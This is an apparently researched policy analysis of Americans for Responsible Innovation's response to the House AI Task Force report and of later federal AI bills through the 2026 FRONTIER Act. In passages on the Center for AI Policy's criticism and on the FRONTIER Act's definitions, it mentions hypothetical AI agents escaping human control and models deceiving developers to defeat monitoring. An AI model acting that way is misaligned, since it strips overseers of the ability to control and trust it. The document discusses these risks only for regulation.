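# Americans for Responsible Innovation on the House Bipartisan AI Task Force's final report

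## What the statement of 17 December 2024 says

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a US nonprofit that lobbies on artificial intelligence policy. On 17 December 2024 it published a short statement on the final report of the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 24 members of the House of Representatives who had spent most of that year studying what Congress should do about AI. ARI praised the report and predicted that legislation would follow. The statement did not identify anything the Task Force had left out or endorse any bill.

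### ARI and the Task Force

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, who had founded a health technology company, started ARI in late 2023 and launched it publicly on 6 March 2024. Carson became president and Gastfriend executive director. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), published at the launch, set out three areas of work. The first was current harms, such as algorithmic bias and interference in elections. The second was national security, including export controls. The third was "emerging risks", meaning threats that are only now appearing and could develop unpredictably as AI grows more capable.

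ARI is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of US nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than a charity. Its founders said at the launch that individuals funded it and that industry did not. Its donors now include institutions. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving, as well as individuals, including both founders. In it, ARI pledges to take no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $3 million over two years for ARI as general support, money that ARI did not have to spend on a particular project. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* lists the grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

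Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the Task Force on 20 February 2024, shortly after ARI was founded, and appointed twelve members each. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the co-chair. In its announcement, the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) said the members would explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and which "guardrails" might be appropriate against current and emerging threats. Lieu and Obernolte later said that the members sat on 20 House committees between them and had consulted more than 100 experts (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). A task force of this kind cannot itself move a bill through the House, but it can advise the standing committees that do.

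The task force made 89 recommendations in a 253-page report with 15 chapters. The members based them on a sectoral approach, in which agencies regulate AI in the fields they already oversee, and Congress neither passes a general AI law nor creates an AI regulator. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would continue to evaluate medical products, including those that contain AI. Obernolte told reporters that the United States should not follow countries that were setting up "a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement", according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. He argued that the existing agencies knew their fields but would need technical staff, testing standards and other federal support.

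Two more terms matter for reading ARI's statement. Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It had become an issue in 2024 because states, including Colorado and California, were passing AI laws while Congress was not. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier risk is the severe harm that such models could cause or enable, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a loss of human control. The closest term ARI uses is "emerging risks". Frontier risk is hard to address sector by sector, since a model with so many uses doesn't fall within any single agency's field.

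### The description and the praise

The statement has three paragraphs. Only the middle one, a quotation from Carson, contains any judgement of the report. The other two describe the report, and reading them as opinion would credit ARI with positions it did not take.

*House AI Task Force Releases Policy Plan*, written by Chris MacKenzie for ARI, says in its opening paragraph that the plan included "principles, forward-looking recommendations, and bipartisan policy proposals". The Speaker's office had used nearly the same wording ten months earlier to announce what the Task Force would try to produce. In December, the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* mentioned principles and recommendations but not proposals. That may be an accident of drafting, but the Task Force had not named specific bills. Its members could not agree on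 the details, as Axios' *What we're watching on tech in 2025* (2025) explained three weeks later, and ARI's summary did not mention this.

In the closing paragraph, MacKenzie wrote that the House report "recommends Congress move forward with" a sectoral approach that keeps humans at the centre of AI decision making. MacKenzie expressed neither approval nor doubt about this recommendation, so the sentence is only weak evidence of whether ARI favoured leaving AI to the existing agencies or objected to it.

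Government Technology's *253-Page House AI Report Offers Lawmakers a Policy Tool* lists seven guiding principles, and MacKenzie mentioned only these two. The human-centred principle concerns AI policy as a whole, but MacKenzie's phrase about decision making is closer to a separate recommendation that people should keep an active role when AI informs high-stakes decisions. MacKenzie then named six areas that the chapters cover, including data privacy, national security and small business. Preemption, which other groups were disputing within days, was covered only by the words "and more".

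The first of the four sentences in Carson's quotation ranks the House report above the "roadmap" for AI policy that a bipartisan group of four senators published in May 2024. If that was a roadmap, Carson said, the House had now produced "a full guidebook for the 119th Congress", which was due to sit from January 2025 to January 2027. This is high praise for the report's breadth and usefulness, but Carson did not attach it to any particular recommendation. Lieu, the task force's co-chair, was more modest, calling the report "only the first step" and admitting that, with AI software and hardware changing so fast, "we don't know what we don't know".

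Carson took the House and Senate reports together as "a strong indicator" of "real legislative movement on AI policy next year" (2025). The prediction is hard to score because movement could mean anything from a committee vote to a signed law, and Carson did not specify a subject or a bill. The evidence for it was also thin. The two reports show that members of both chambers were paying attention to AI, but a lack of attention had not been the obstacle. By The Hill's count, lawmakers had introduced more than 100 AI bills in the session then ending, and most had failed.

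Other observers that winter were more cautious than Carson. Six days after the statement, Chow (2024), in *Congress May Finally Take on AI in 2025*, expected that passing anything would be difficult. Axios expected disagreement over details to persist, and reported that some on Capitol Hill would rather enforce existing laws than write new ones. Carson's optimism was closer to that of Obernolte, whom Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* described as hopeful about action on AI.

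In the third sentence, Carson praised the lawmakers behind the report for "doing their research", "working across the aisle" and seeing what AI implied for many areas, "from our workforce, to national security, to our kids". The task force's consultations with experts and its even split between the parties support the first two compliments. In the list of areas, workers and children fit most naturally under ARI's heading of current harms, and national security is a heading of its own. Nothing in the list matches the remaining heading, emerging risks. The omission may mean little, because Carson was giving examples and "national security" can include the misuse of very capable models. That phrase is the closest the statement comes to frontier risk.

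Carson ended by comparing Congress's approach to AI with its "delayed response" to social media, calling the difference "night and day". This is fair as a remark about preparation, since the House had a cross-party study of AI two years after ChatGPT appeared, but it was premature about results, because Congress had not yet passed a general law on AI safety. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, used the same history as a warning. It compared waiting to act on AI with what had happened when social media emerged, in a response that Iyer and Hendrix (2024) collected that week in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*.

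### The Senate roadmap as a measure

Press releases welcoming congressional reports are usually polite, so a missing criticism may mean very little. ARI's response to the Senate roadmap seven months earlier is a better basis for comparison, because it shows what the group chose to add to its praise.

ARI's response to the Senate roadmap was also warm. On 15 May 2024 Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, commended Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young for their leadership and called the roadmap's coverage "an impressive achievement". Like Carson in December, Gastfriend listed no omission and named no bill. But Gastfriend also said that Congress "needs to advance legislation that builds upon this framework" because AI systems were rapidly becoming more capable. Gastfriend singled out one measure, full funding of the AI work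 for which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had requested money. NIST is the federal agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, and ARI had already helped to lead a joint letter supporting its request.

Gastfriend also said that the window for US leadership on global AI policy was "shrinking" and that "the cost of inaction is too high". Gastfriend praised the roadmap in areas including current harms, "emerging threats", innovation and national security, and offered to work with the senators to "refine and expand" it.

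By comparison, the December statement makes no request. Carson predicted that Congress would legislate, whereas Gastfriend had told Congress that it must. The statement does not mention NIST or any other agency or budget line that ARI wanted funded, and it omits the emerging threats that Gastfriend had named. Carson did not warn what would follow if Congress did not legislate, or offer to improve on the Task Force's work.

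Format and timing explain some of the difference. Gastfriend's text was a formal statement by one officer, more than two and a half times as long as Carson's quotation, while the December text was a news item with a quotation in the middle. In May the sitting Congress had more than seven months left. By 17 December it had about two weeks, after which every unpassed bill would lapse and have to be reintroduced. After the November election, ARI had still published a list of twelve bills it wanted passed before the year ended, which MacKenzie (2024) presented as easy wins in *The Lame Duck Dozen*. ARI left these requests out of its comment on the Task Force. The text does not show whether it did so deliberately or just because short press releases usually omit such details.

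### Contact with Task Force members, and other comments

ARI knew some of the Task Force's members. On 22 May 2024, a week after the Senate roadmap, it held a forum at the US Capitol Visitor Center. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum* (Gastfriend, 2024) described the event the next day. Carson moderated a panel of three House Democrats, including Task Force members Lieu and Don Beyer of Virginia. The third panelist, Jim Himes of Connecticut, was not on the Task Force. Republican Senators Todd Young and Joni Ernst also took part in the forum.

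Lieu spoke about competition with foreign adversaries, who in Lieu's view could catch up with Western language models much sooner than with American fighter jets. Beyer hoped the Task Force would examine which parts of President Biden's AI executive order Congress could put into law. Carson, for ARI, described the aim as a framework that would balance current harms, "emerging risks" and innovation. Carson used "emerging risks", ARI's term for the newer dangers, in connection with an event where two Task Force members spoke, but left it out of the comment on their report seven months later.

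Later in 2024, ARI gave Beyer one of its four "Responsible AI Champions" awards. MacKenzie (2024), in *ARI Recognizes 2024 Responsible AI Champions*, cited Beyer's place on the Task Force and role in introducing a bill on reporting AI security and safety incidents.

None of this explains the tone of the December statement. Such contact is routine for a lobbying group, and others who had it still criticized the report. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was among the experts the Task Force heard. In the collection by Iyer and Hendrix, she listed "notable gaps" in the report and then thanked Lieu by name.

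No second comment by ARI on the report turned up in coverage from December 2024 and January 2025. The Hill and Government Technology did not quote the group in their articles on the release, and none of the fifteen reactions that Iyer and Hendrix gathered came from ARI. The group may have commented on social media or in other outlets. Carson did speak to the press that week on a different subject. In Axios' *2024 year in tech reflections* (2024), published on 19 December, Carson named the fall of the wall "between AI developers and the defense industry" as the event of the year. Carson said it would give the incoming Trump administration new tools for national security, but also raise more questions about how to deploy them safely "with human oversight".

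## What the report says about frontier risk, and what other groups found missing

The Task Force wrote little about frontier risk. The recommendations closest to the subject call for research, better testing, congressional oversight and further study. None would require a developer to test a model, disclose the results or hold back a release. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected to this in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024), published on 17 December 2024, the same day as the report and ARI's statement. Most of the other groups that commented that week had different complaints, such as the lack of firm measures against discrimination or the growing number of state AI laws.

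Sources disagree on how many recommendations the report makes. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) counts 66 findings and 89 recommendations, as do most accounts. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 85 recommendations, a number that may come from an unfinished version. The copy held by the American National Standards Institute has a placeholder cover, and its opening letter mentions 85 recommendations although the body contains 89.

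### The principles

One of the report's seven guiding principles is that lawmakers should ask whether an AI problem is new before they legislate on it. If a bank uses AI to turn down borrowers because of their race, anti-discrimination law already applies, and a separate AI law might only duplicate it. But the Task Force accepted that some problems are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist", and the Center for AI Policy quoted this passage with approval. For issues that had emerged recently, the members wanted to examine more thoroughly how well existing regulation fits. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would plausibly be a new problem, so this principle leaves room for rules on frontier AI.

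Two other principles make such rules less likely to come soon. The Task Force wanted "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", as Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* reported, and it wanted Congress to legislate incrementally as the technology changes. Incremental lawmaking works best when early failures are small enough to learn from. A biased hiring tool, for example, leads to complaints and lawsuits that show legislators what to fix, but the worst harms frontier AI might enable could come without that kind of warning.

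The report's introduction acknowledges that some AI threats may need new regulatory frameworks, but the Center for AI Policy found too little in the chapters about how or when to create them.

### Research, national security and open models

The chapter on research, development and standards (pages 54 to 77) covers the evaluation of AI models, which means measuring what a model can do and how reliably it behaves. Without evaluation, a regulator could not enforce a rule about dangerous capabilities. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours light regulation of new technology, agreed with the Task Force that evaluation was an immature field. In the reactions collected by Iyer and Hendrix, he complained that current methods rely more on "vibes" than on verifiable results.

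In response, the Task Force called for more investment in research, evaluation and standards, along with support for NIST. It wanted the standards to be developed through an open process, with heavy industry participation and decisions based on technical merit. Such standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory. Testing at the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, was also voluntary. Developers gave the institute access to their models by agreement, and it could not demand access or block a release. The Center for AI Policy listed eight things in the report that it supported, including NIST's standards work. The list did not include a new power for the institute, although a group that wanted binding rules would have had good reason to welcome one.

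The Task Force's chapter on national security (pages 39 to 53) dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI. It recommended congressional oversight of AI in national security, more AI training at the Defense Department, continued scrutiny of policy on autonomous weapons, and international cooperation on military AI. The Center for AI Policy also credited the members with supporting meaningful human control over nuclear weapons. These measures would give duties to Congress and the armed forces but no new obligations to a company selling a general-purpose model to the public. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, thought the whole report was "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration" and saw its emphasis on national security as part of that.

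The report discusses frontier risk most directly in its chapter on open and closed systems (pages 155 to 161). A developer makes a model open by publishing its weights, the numerical values set during training. Anyone can then download, alter and run the model. The developer cannot stop users from removing the model's safeguards, or recall the model if it later turns out to be dangerous.

The Task Force found limited evidence at the time for restricting open models, but wanted Congress to keep monitoring their risks. It recommended that policy focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats, and that the government evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of AI's capabilities. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in the collection by Iyer and Hendrix, compared the Task Force's call for better evidence to earlier advice from the National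 Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The agency had advised the government to build its capacity to monitor and assess AI harms. Such monitoring could lead to binding rules later, but the Task Force did not propose a level of danger at which Congress should act.

The members did not present the report as complete. They called it "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress", in a passage quoted by CRA, and described it as a tool for evaluating policy proposals. Page 248 lists areas for future exploration. Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) quoted the members' admission that many relevant issues "were not fully explored". An idea's absence from the report is therefore weak evidence that the members considered and rejected it.

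### State laws

The Task Force's chapter on preemption (pages 23 to 30) makes only one recommendation, to study the rules that already apply to AI across sectors. Preemption matters for frontier risk because the states were then more likely than Congress to pass binding rules for developers. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harms from frontier models in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A broad federal preemption law could have blocked similar state laws.

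Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the report's flexible and incremental approach but said that it "completely punts" on state laws. In the collection by Iyer and Hendrix, he argued that this gap could make the other recommendations irrelevant. Colorado had passed an AI law in May, Connecticut had come close, and Texas was considering one. If many states followed in 2025, developers would face a patchwork of rules regardless of Congress's views on light regulation. Thierer feared that this would bring European-style technology regulation to the United States. Chilson also wanted Congress to deal with the "growing thicket of state laws".

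The ACLU's Venzke, by contrast, argued that states had long tried out protections before Congress adopted them, and that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. Common Sense Media also asked for a federal minimum and support for state efforts.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, took a third view. He believed the preemption chapter highlighted the benefits of replacing state laws with one national framework. He also praised the report for specifying what to regulate, who should do it and how. That praise is hard to reconcile with the preemption chapter, whose only recommendation is a study. Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) more accurately described the report as largely "broad principles rather than prescriptive policy solutions".

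### Acting before or after harm

The sharpest disagreement about safety was over when regulators should act. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, in the collection by Iyer and Hendrix, called the Task Force's approach "ex-post", meaning that regulators step in after a product has caused harm, and said this was insufficient for AI safety. Fazlullah wanted Congress to require basic guardrails, transparency and "safety-by-design" early in development, so that a company would have to consider how its product might hurt people while the product was still easy to change. Fazlullah argued that serious and preventable harms would persist without such requirements.

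Common Sense Media focused mostly on ordinary users, especially children. It supported the recommendations on AI literacy and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and did not mention weapons or loss of control in its complaint. Its reasoning about timing applies even more strongly to those dangers, because courts and regulators can do little to repair such large harms.

Other groups wanted checks before release for different reasons. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, proposed that companies assess an algorithm's likely effects before deploying it. Wiley, of the Leadership Conference, wanted regular testing of AI systems and a ban on biased ones. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the ACLU both backed the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill then before Congress. Brennan found "few meaningful policy recommendations" on the harms the members had themselves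 described, including bias and worker displacement.

The case for the Task Force's approach is that if Congress legislates on the basis of guesses, it may ban useful products and still miss the real problems. Chilson welcomed the Task Force's preference for demonstrable harms over speculative risks, and its refusal to accept what he called "AI doom" scenarios. He added that AI can reduce existing dangers, such as fatal errors in medical diagnosis, so delaying it also harms people. Castro, like Obernolte, preferred to work through existing agencies, and argued that targeted rules can address truly novel risks without sweeping mandates or untested ideas.

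Some groups that did not oppose regulation also supported this position. The ACLU wanted lawmakers to address "real – not speculative – harms", partly because broad rules on deepfakes or open models could restrict free speech. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, said the real "x-risk", or existential risk, was the lack of data privacy.

Whether the standard is suitable depends on what counts as a demonstration. If only an injury that has already happened counts, the standard is unsuited to mass-casualty weapons, because the first case could be the disaster. The standard is much easier to defend if a controlled test can demonstrate a danger, since evaluators could show that a model gives real help with a pathogen before anyone misuses it. The Task Force was interested in evaluation, which fits the second reading, but it left testing voluntary, so a developer could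 decline to produce the evidence that would justify a rule.

### The criticism on catastrophic risk

The Center for AI Policy was a Washington nonprofit that worked on the catastrophic risks of AI. In a statement, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, commended the "landmark report" and praised the leadership of Obernolte and Lieu. But he expressed "serious reservations" about the report's neglect of catastrophic risks and made three specific complaints of unequal strength.

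The Center for AI Policy reported that the word "catastrophic" appears only once in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote. (Other accounts give 253 pages, probably because they exclude the front matter.) This suggests that the members did not treat catastrophic risk as a separate topic, although they did discuss weapons of mass destruction without using the word.

The center complained that the discussion of those weapons "implicitly assumes" AI will never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states in building them. This is an overstatement, because the Task Force recommended evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of AI capabilities. It would have had little reason to do so if it had permanently ruled out the threat. A narrower complaint is easier to defend, since the Task Force did not say what the government should do if an evaluation found that a model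 could give such help, or who could then stop its release.

The center's last complaint was that the report does not discuss advanced AI agents escaping human control. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The Task Force did recommend human oversight, but for cases such as weapons and high-stakes decisions, where an institution chooses how much to delegate to a machine. The center was worried about a system that could evade its human supervisors, in which case keeping a person in charge of each important decision would not be enough. Chilson, who praised the rejection of "AI doom," and the center both believed that the Task Force had given Congress no reason to legislate against loss of control.

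The dispute was partly about institutions. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Administration, a federal agency that could issue its own regulations. This was incompatible with the report's sectoral approach, and more discussion of catastrophic risk would not have settled the difference.

Readers of the press that week could easily have missed these objections. Iyer and Hendrix included the center among their fifteen reactions but printed only the opening of its statement, which is all praise. None of the other fourteen respondents complained about catastrophic risk. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* described the responses as positive, with mixed concerns. ARI's silence on the subject was therefore ordinary that week, though more notable because the group worked on emerging risks.

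The Center for AI Policy published its original statement on the same day as ARI's, and Common Sense Media's objection appeared three days later. Both groups praised parts of the report while naming what they thought it lacked. The center's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025), published on 7 January, repeated the count of the word "catastrophic" and promoted an article by Green-Lowe in The Hill on how Congress had "dropped the ball on AI safety". ARI's statement does not include or endorse either group's objections.

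## What ARI asked Congress to do before and after the report

ARI made its specific requests to Congress in letters and in statements on individual bills. In 2024 it asked Congress to fund the federal body that tests AI models and to establish it in law. By 2026 it wanted Congress to make testing mandatory and was campaigning against proposals to override state AI laws.

### The 2024 letters and Carson's forecast

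More than 90 organisations signed the NIST funding letter that ARI helped lead in spring 2024. That October, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, led a second letter, in which more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits asked Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law before the end of the year. The Commerce Department had set up the institute without a statute, so a new administration could close or redirect it. Congress did not pass such a law before the session ended.

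Technology companies could easily support these requests because the institute's testing was voluntary. The requests also fitted the Task Force's recommendations on evaluation and standards, which is one plausible reason ARI found nothing to criticise in December 2024.

Carson's forecast of "real legislative movement" in 2025 came true only loosely. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The annual defence act that December also set some AI requirements for the Pentagon. Neither law imposed safety duties on frontier model developers.

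The year's biggest congressional fight over AI was about a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, which the House passed in May as part of a budget bill. ARI opposed the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Carson had not predicted whether Congress would move towards more rules or fewer, and much of the movement was towards fewer.

### The American Leadership in AI Act

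ARI continued to support federal testing and standards. In February 2026, Carson endorsed the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act and praised its support for "NIST-led standards and national lab testbeds" (Office of Sen. Young, 2026). The bill would write CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, into law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

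On 27 April 2026 Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which combines more than 20 proposals to carry out many of the Task Force's recommendations. MacKenzie listed the main ones for ARI in *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*. The bill would write into law both CAISI, with $10 million, and a national programme that gives researchers computing power and data. It would also protect whistleblowers in the AI industry and give victims of deepfakes legal remedies. MacKenzie described its standards and testing frameworks for AI companies as voluntary.

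Carson called the bill "a thoughtful proposal for accelerating American innovation" but warned Congress not to treat it as a reason to override state laws. If the bill was the prologue to a national framework, Carson said, "Act I needs to be mandatory testing and evaluation, not preemption". This is ARI's clearest comment on what was missing from the agenda that grew out of the Task Force's report. But Carson was discussing a bill, 16 months after the December statement, so the remark does not show that Carson saw the same gap in 2024.

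The politics had also changed. Carson said the White House and the technology industry were "furiously lobbying" for a law that would replace state rules with voluntary commitments. A voluntary testing programme is a modest gain alongside state laws, but if Congress overrides those laws in exchange for the programme, the public could end up with fewer binding protections than before.

### The June draft and the case for one standard

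Obernolte's next proposal, the Great American AI Act, went much further. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, published for comment before formal introduction. The contents list in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) includes transparency duties for frontier developers, outside audits and whistleblower protections. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. In a list of questions and answers, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put the centre's current funding at $15 million, already more than the April bill had offered.

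In return, the draft would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The sponsors' Q&A listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as frontier safety laws that the federal framework would take over. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws, but the sponsors' account is better evidence of what they intended.

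ARI opposed the draft on the day it appeared. MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* quoted Carson as saying that it would turn a floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling" and that tying states' hands would be "a generational mistake". ARI had already joined Public Citizen, Encode and other groups in gathering thousands of petitions from voters in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. It also ran advertisements there against freezing state laws.

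The sponsors had tried to limit the effect on states by leaving them free to regulate deployment, the stage at which a company offers a finished model to users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that this division between development and deployment does not work in practice. A business that builds a hiring tool on another company's model usually cannot see the training data or change the model itself. If the model discriminates, the developer has the evidence and is able to fix the problem. ARI applied the same reasoning to frontier risk, since only developers have the information that state transparency and audit laws require.

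ARI overstated its case when it called development the only layer where anyone can reduce a model's risks, since a company can also filter a chatbot's answers or restrict who may use it. The argument about evidence is stronger, because a state that regulated only deployers could not learn how a developer had tested whether its model could help with weapons, or how well it protected the model's weights.

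In the same paper, ARI said it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework just because it fell short of what ARI wanted. It objected to giving up state authority for a framework with "no substantive requirements for model safety". The draft included outside audits and transparency duties, so that description is accurate only if "substantive" means a rule about how safe a model must be.

Obernolte and Trahan set out the opposing case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They said that many of the state efforts reflected "serious work", but that the risks of AI do not stop at state lines. They also wanted a framework that would survive changes of Congress and president, which they believed only a law written by both parties could do. Frontier developers also usually release the same model nationwide, so different state audit and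 reporting rules can add cost without adding safety. This argument is strongest when the national rule is at least as demanding as the state rules it replaces.

Five days after the release, Trahan still hoped for action in 2026 and was willing to revise the text, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

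On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the revised bill as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. A release from Trahan's side, republished by Capitol Releases, describes the bill as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions."

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given weapons help that was not publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. This central definition includes loss of control, which the Center for AI Policy had complained the Task Force ignored.

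A developer's duties depend on its size. Each category in the table also carries the duties of the ones above it.

| Category | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
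| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system, and the bill does not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That could become a weakness if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

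A safety framework is a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, at what level it considers a capability dangerous, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these plans. A large developer that ignored its own plan would be breaking the law, so the bill would make testing compulsory, as Carson had asked in April, though the company would still choose many of the tests.

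In the yearly audit, a third party checks whether a large developer has followed its framework. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier must report at least every six months and may recommend changes. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do in response, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that is adequate.

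Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Fines for breaking the transparency and reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who joined the system could also sue.

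The Secretary of Commerce could also halt the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning in urgent cases. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break an order could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could use other powers to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

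### ARI's objections and the bill text

ARI responded more favorably than it had in June. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the sponsors with addressing some of the critics' concerns, and Carson praised the power to halt deployment. The text supports most of ARI's remaining objections, though some are overstated.

Carson said that the bill would preempt state laws at once, while the market for private verifiers would take years to build. The preemption section has no start date, so it would apply from enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer would then have up to a year after the first available verifier received a licence. Even with no other delay, the first verifier might not have to start work for about a year and a half. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence,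 so Carson's estimate of "years" is reasonable.

Other federal duties would begin sooner. The report that accompanies a new model has no delayed start, the Under Secretary must open a channel for incident reports within 180 days, and frameworks and compliance audits are due after a year. A state could still lose its power to require a framework up to a year before the federal requirement applied.

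The bill's wording adds some uncertainty about which state laws it would displace. States could not adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill does not define "new", and a court might read it as sparing existing laws. But the sponsors appear to have meant to displace existing laws too. Their summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an independent analysis of the bill.

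ARI also feared that judges would apply the preemption to ordinary safety problems affecting patients and consumers. The bill's sections on transparency and audits refer repeatedly to catastrophic risk, which limits their reach. The section on incident reporting is broader. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill's definition of a developer for this purpose includes any company that builds an AI model. A state law requiring makers of medical AI to report malfunctions could therefore be preempted. The bill does protect general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for companies that deploy AI, and laws on harm to minors.

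The preemption has no end date, as Carson said. The sponsors had narrowed its subject matter since June but dropped its three-year limit. *Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that the preemption does not depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, states would still be unable to pass their own. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the preemption if the federal duties are struck down.

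The bill gave whistleblowers a limited way to report violations, although ARI said it gave them none. Any "member of the public", a term that would ordinarily include a company's employees, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the channel covers incidents rather than every breach of the law, such as ignoring a framework. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The bill also lacks the June draft's protection against retaliation, so an employee who used the channel would risk being fired. The sponsors may have left that protection out because they carried over only the draft's Commerce provisions. State whistleblower laws might survive, since the three areas of preemption do not mention them.

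ARI's last objection was about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. The bill requires no government approval before release. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and Carson argued that companies with a strong incentive to release should not be making that calculation. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would also assess whether the benefits outweigh the risk, but could not block a release. The bill's penalties mostly enforce access and reporting, although the Under Secretary could write rules that make some corrective action mandatory.

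How much this matters depends on when the Secretary can halt a model. If that is only when a disaster is close, a company could release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits and face no order to stop. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act as soon as a model posed that chance. A developer would probably challenge that reading in court.

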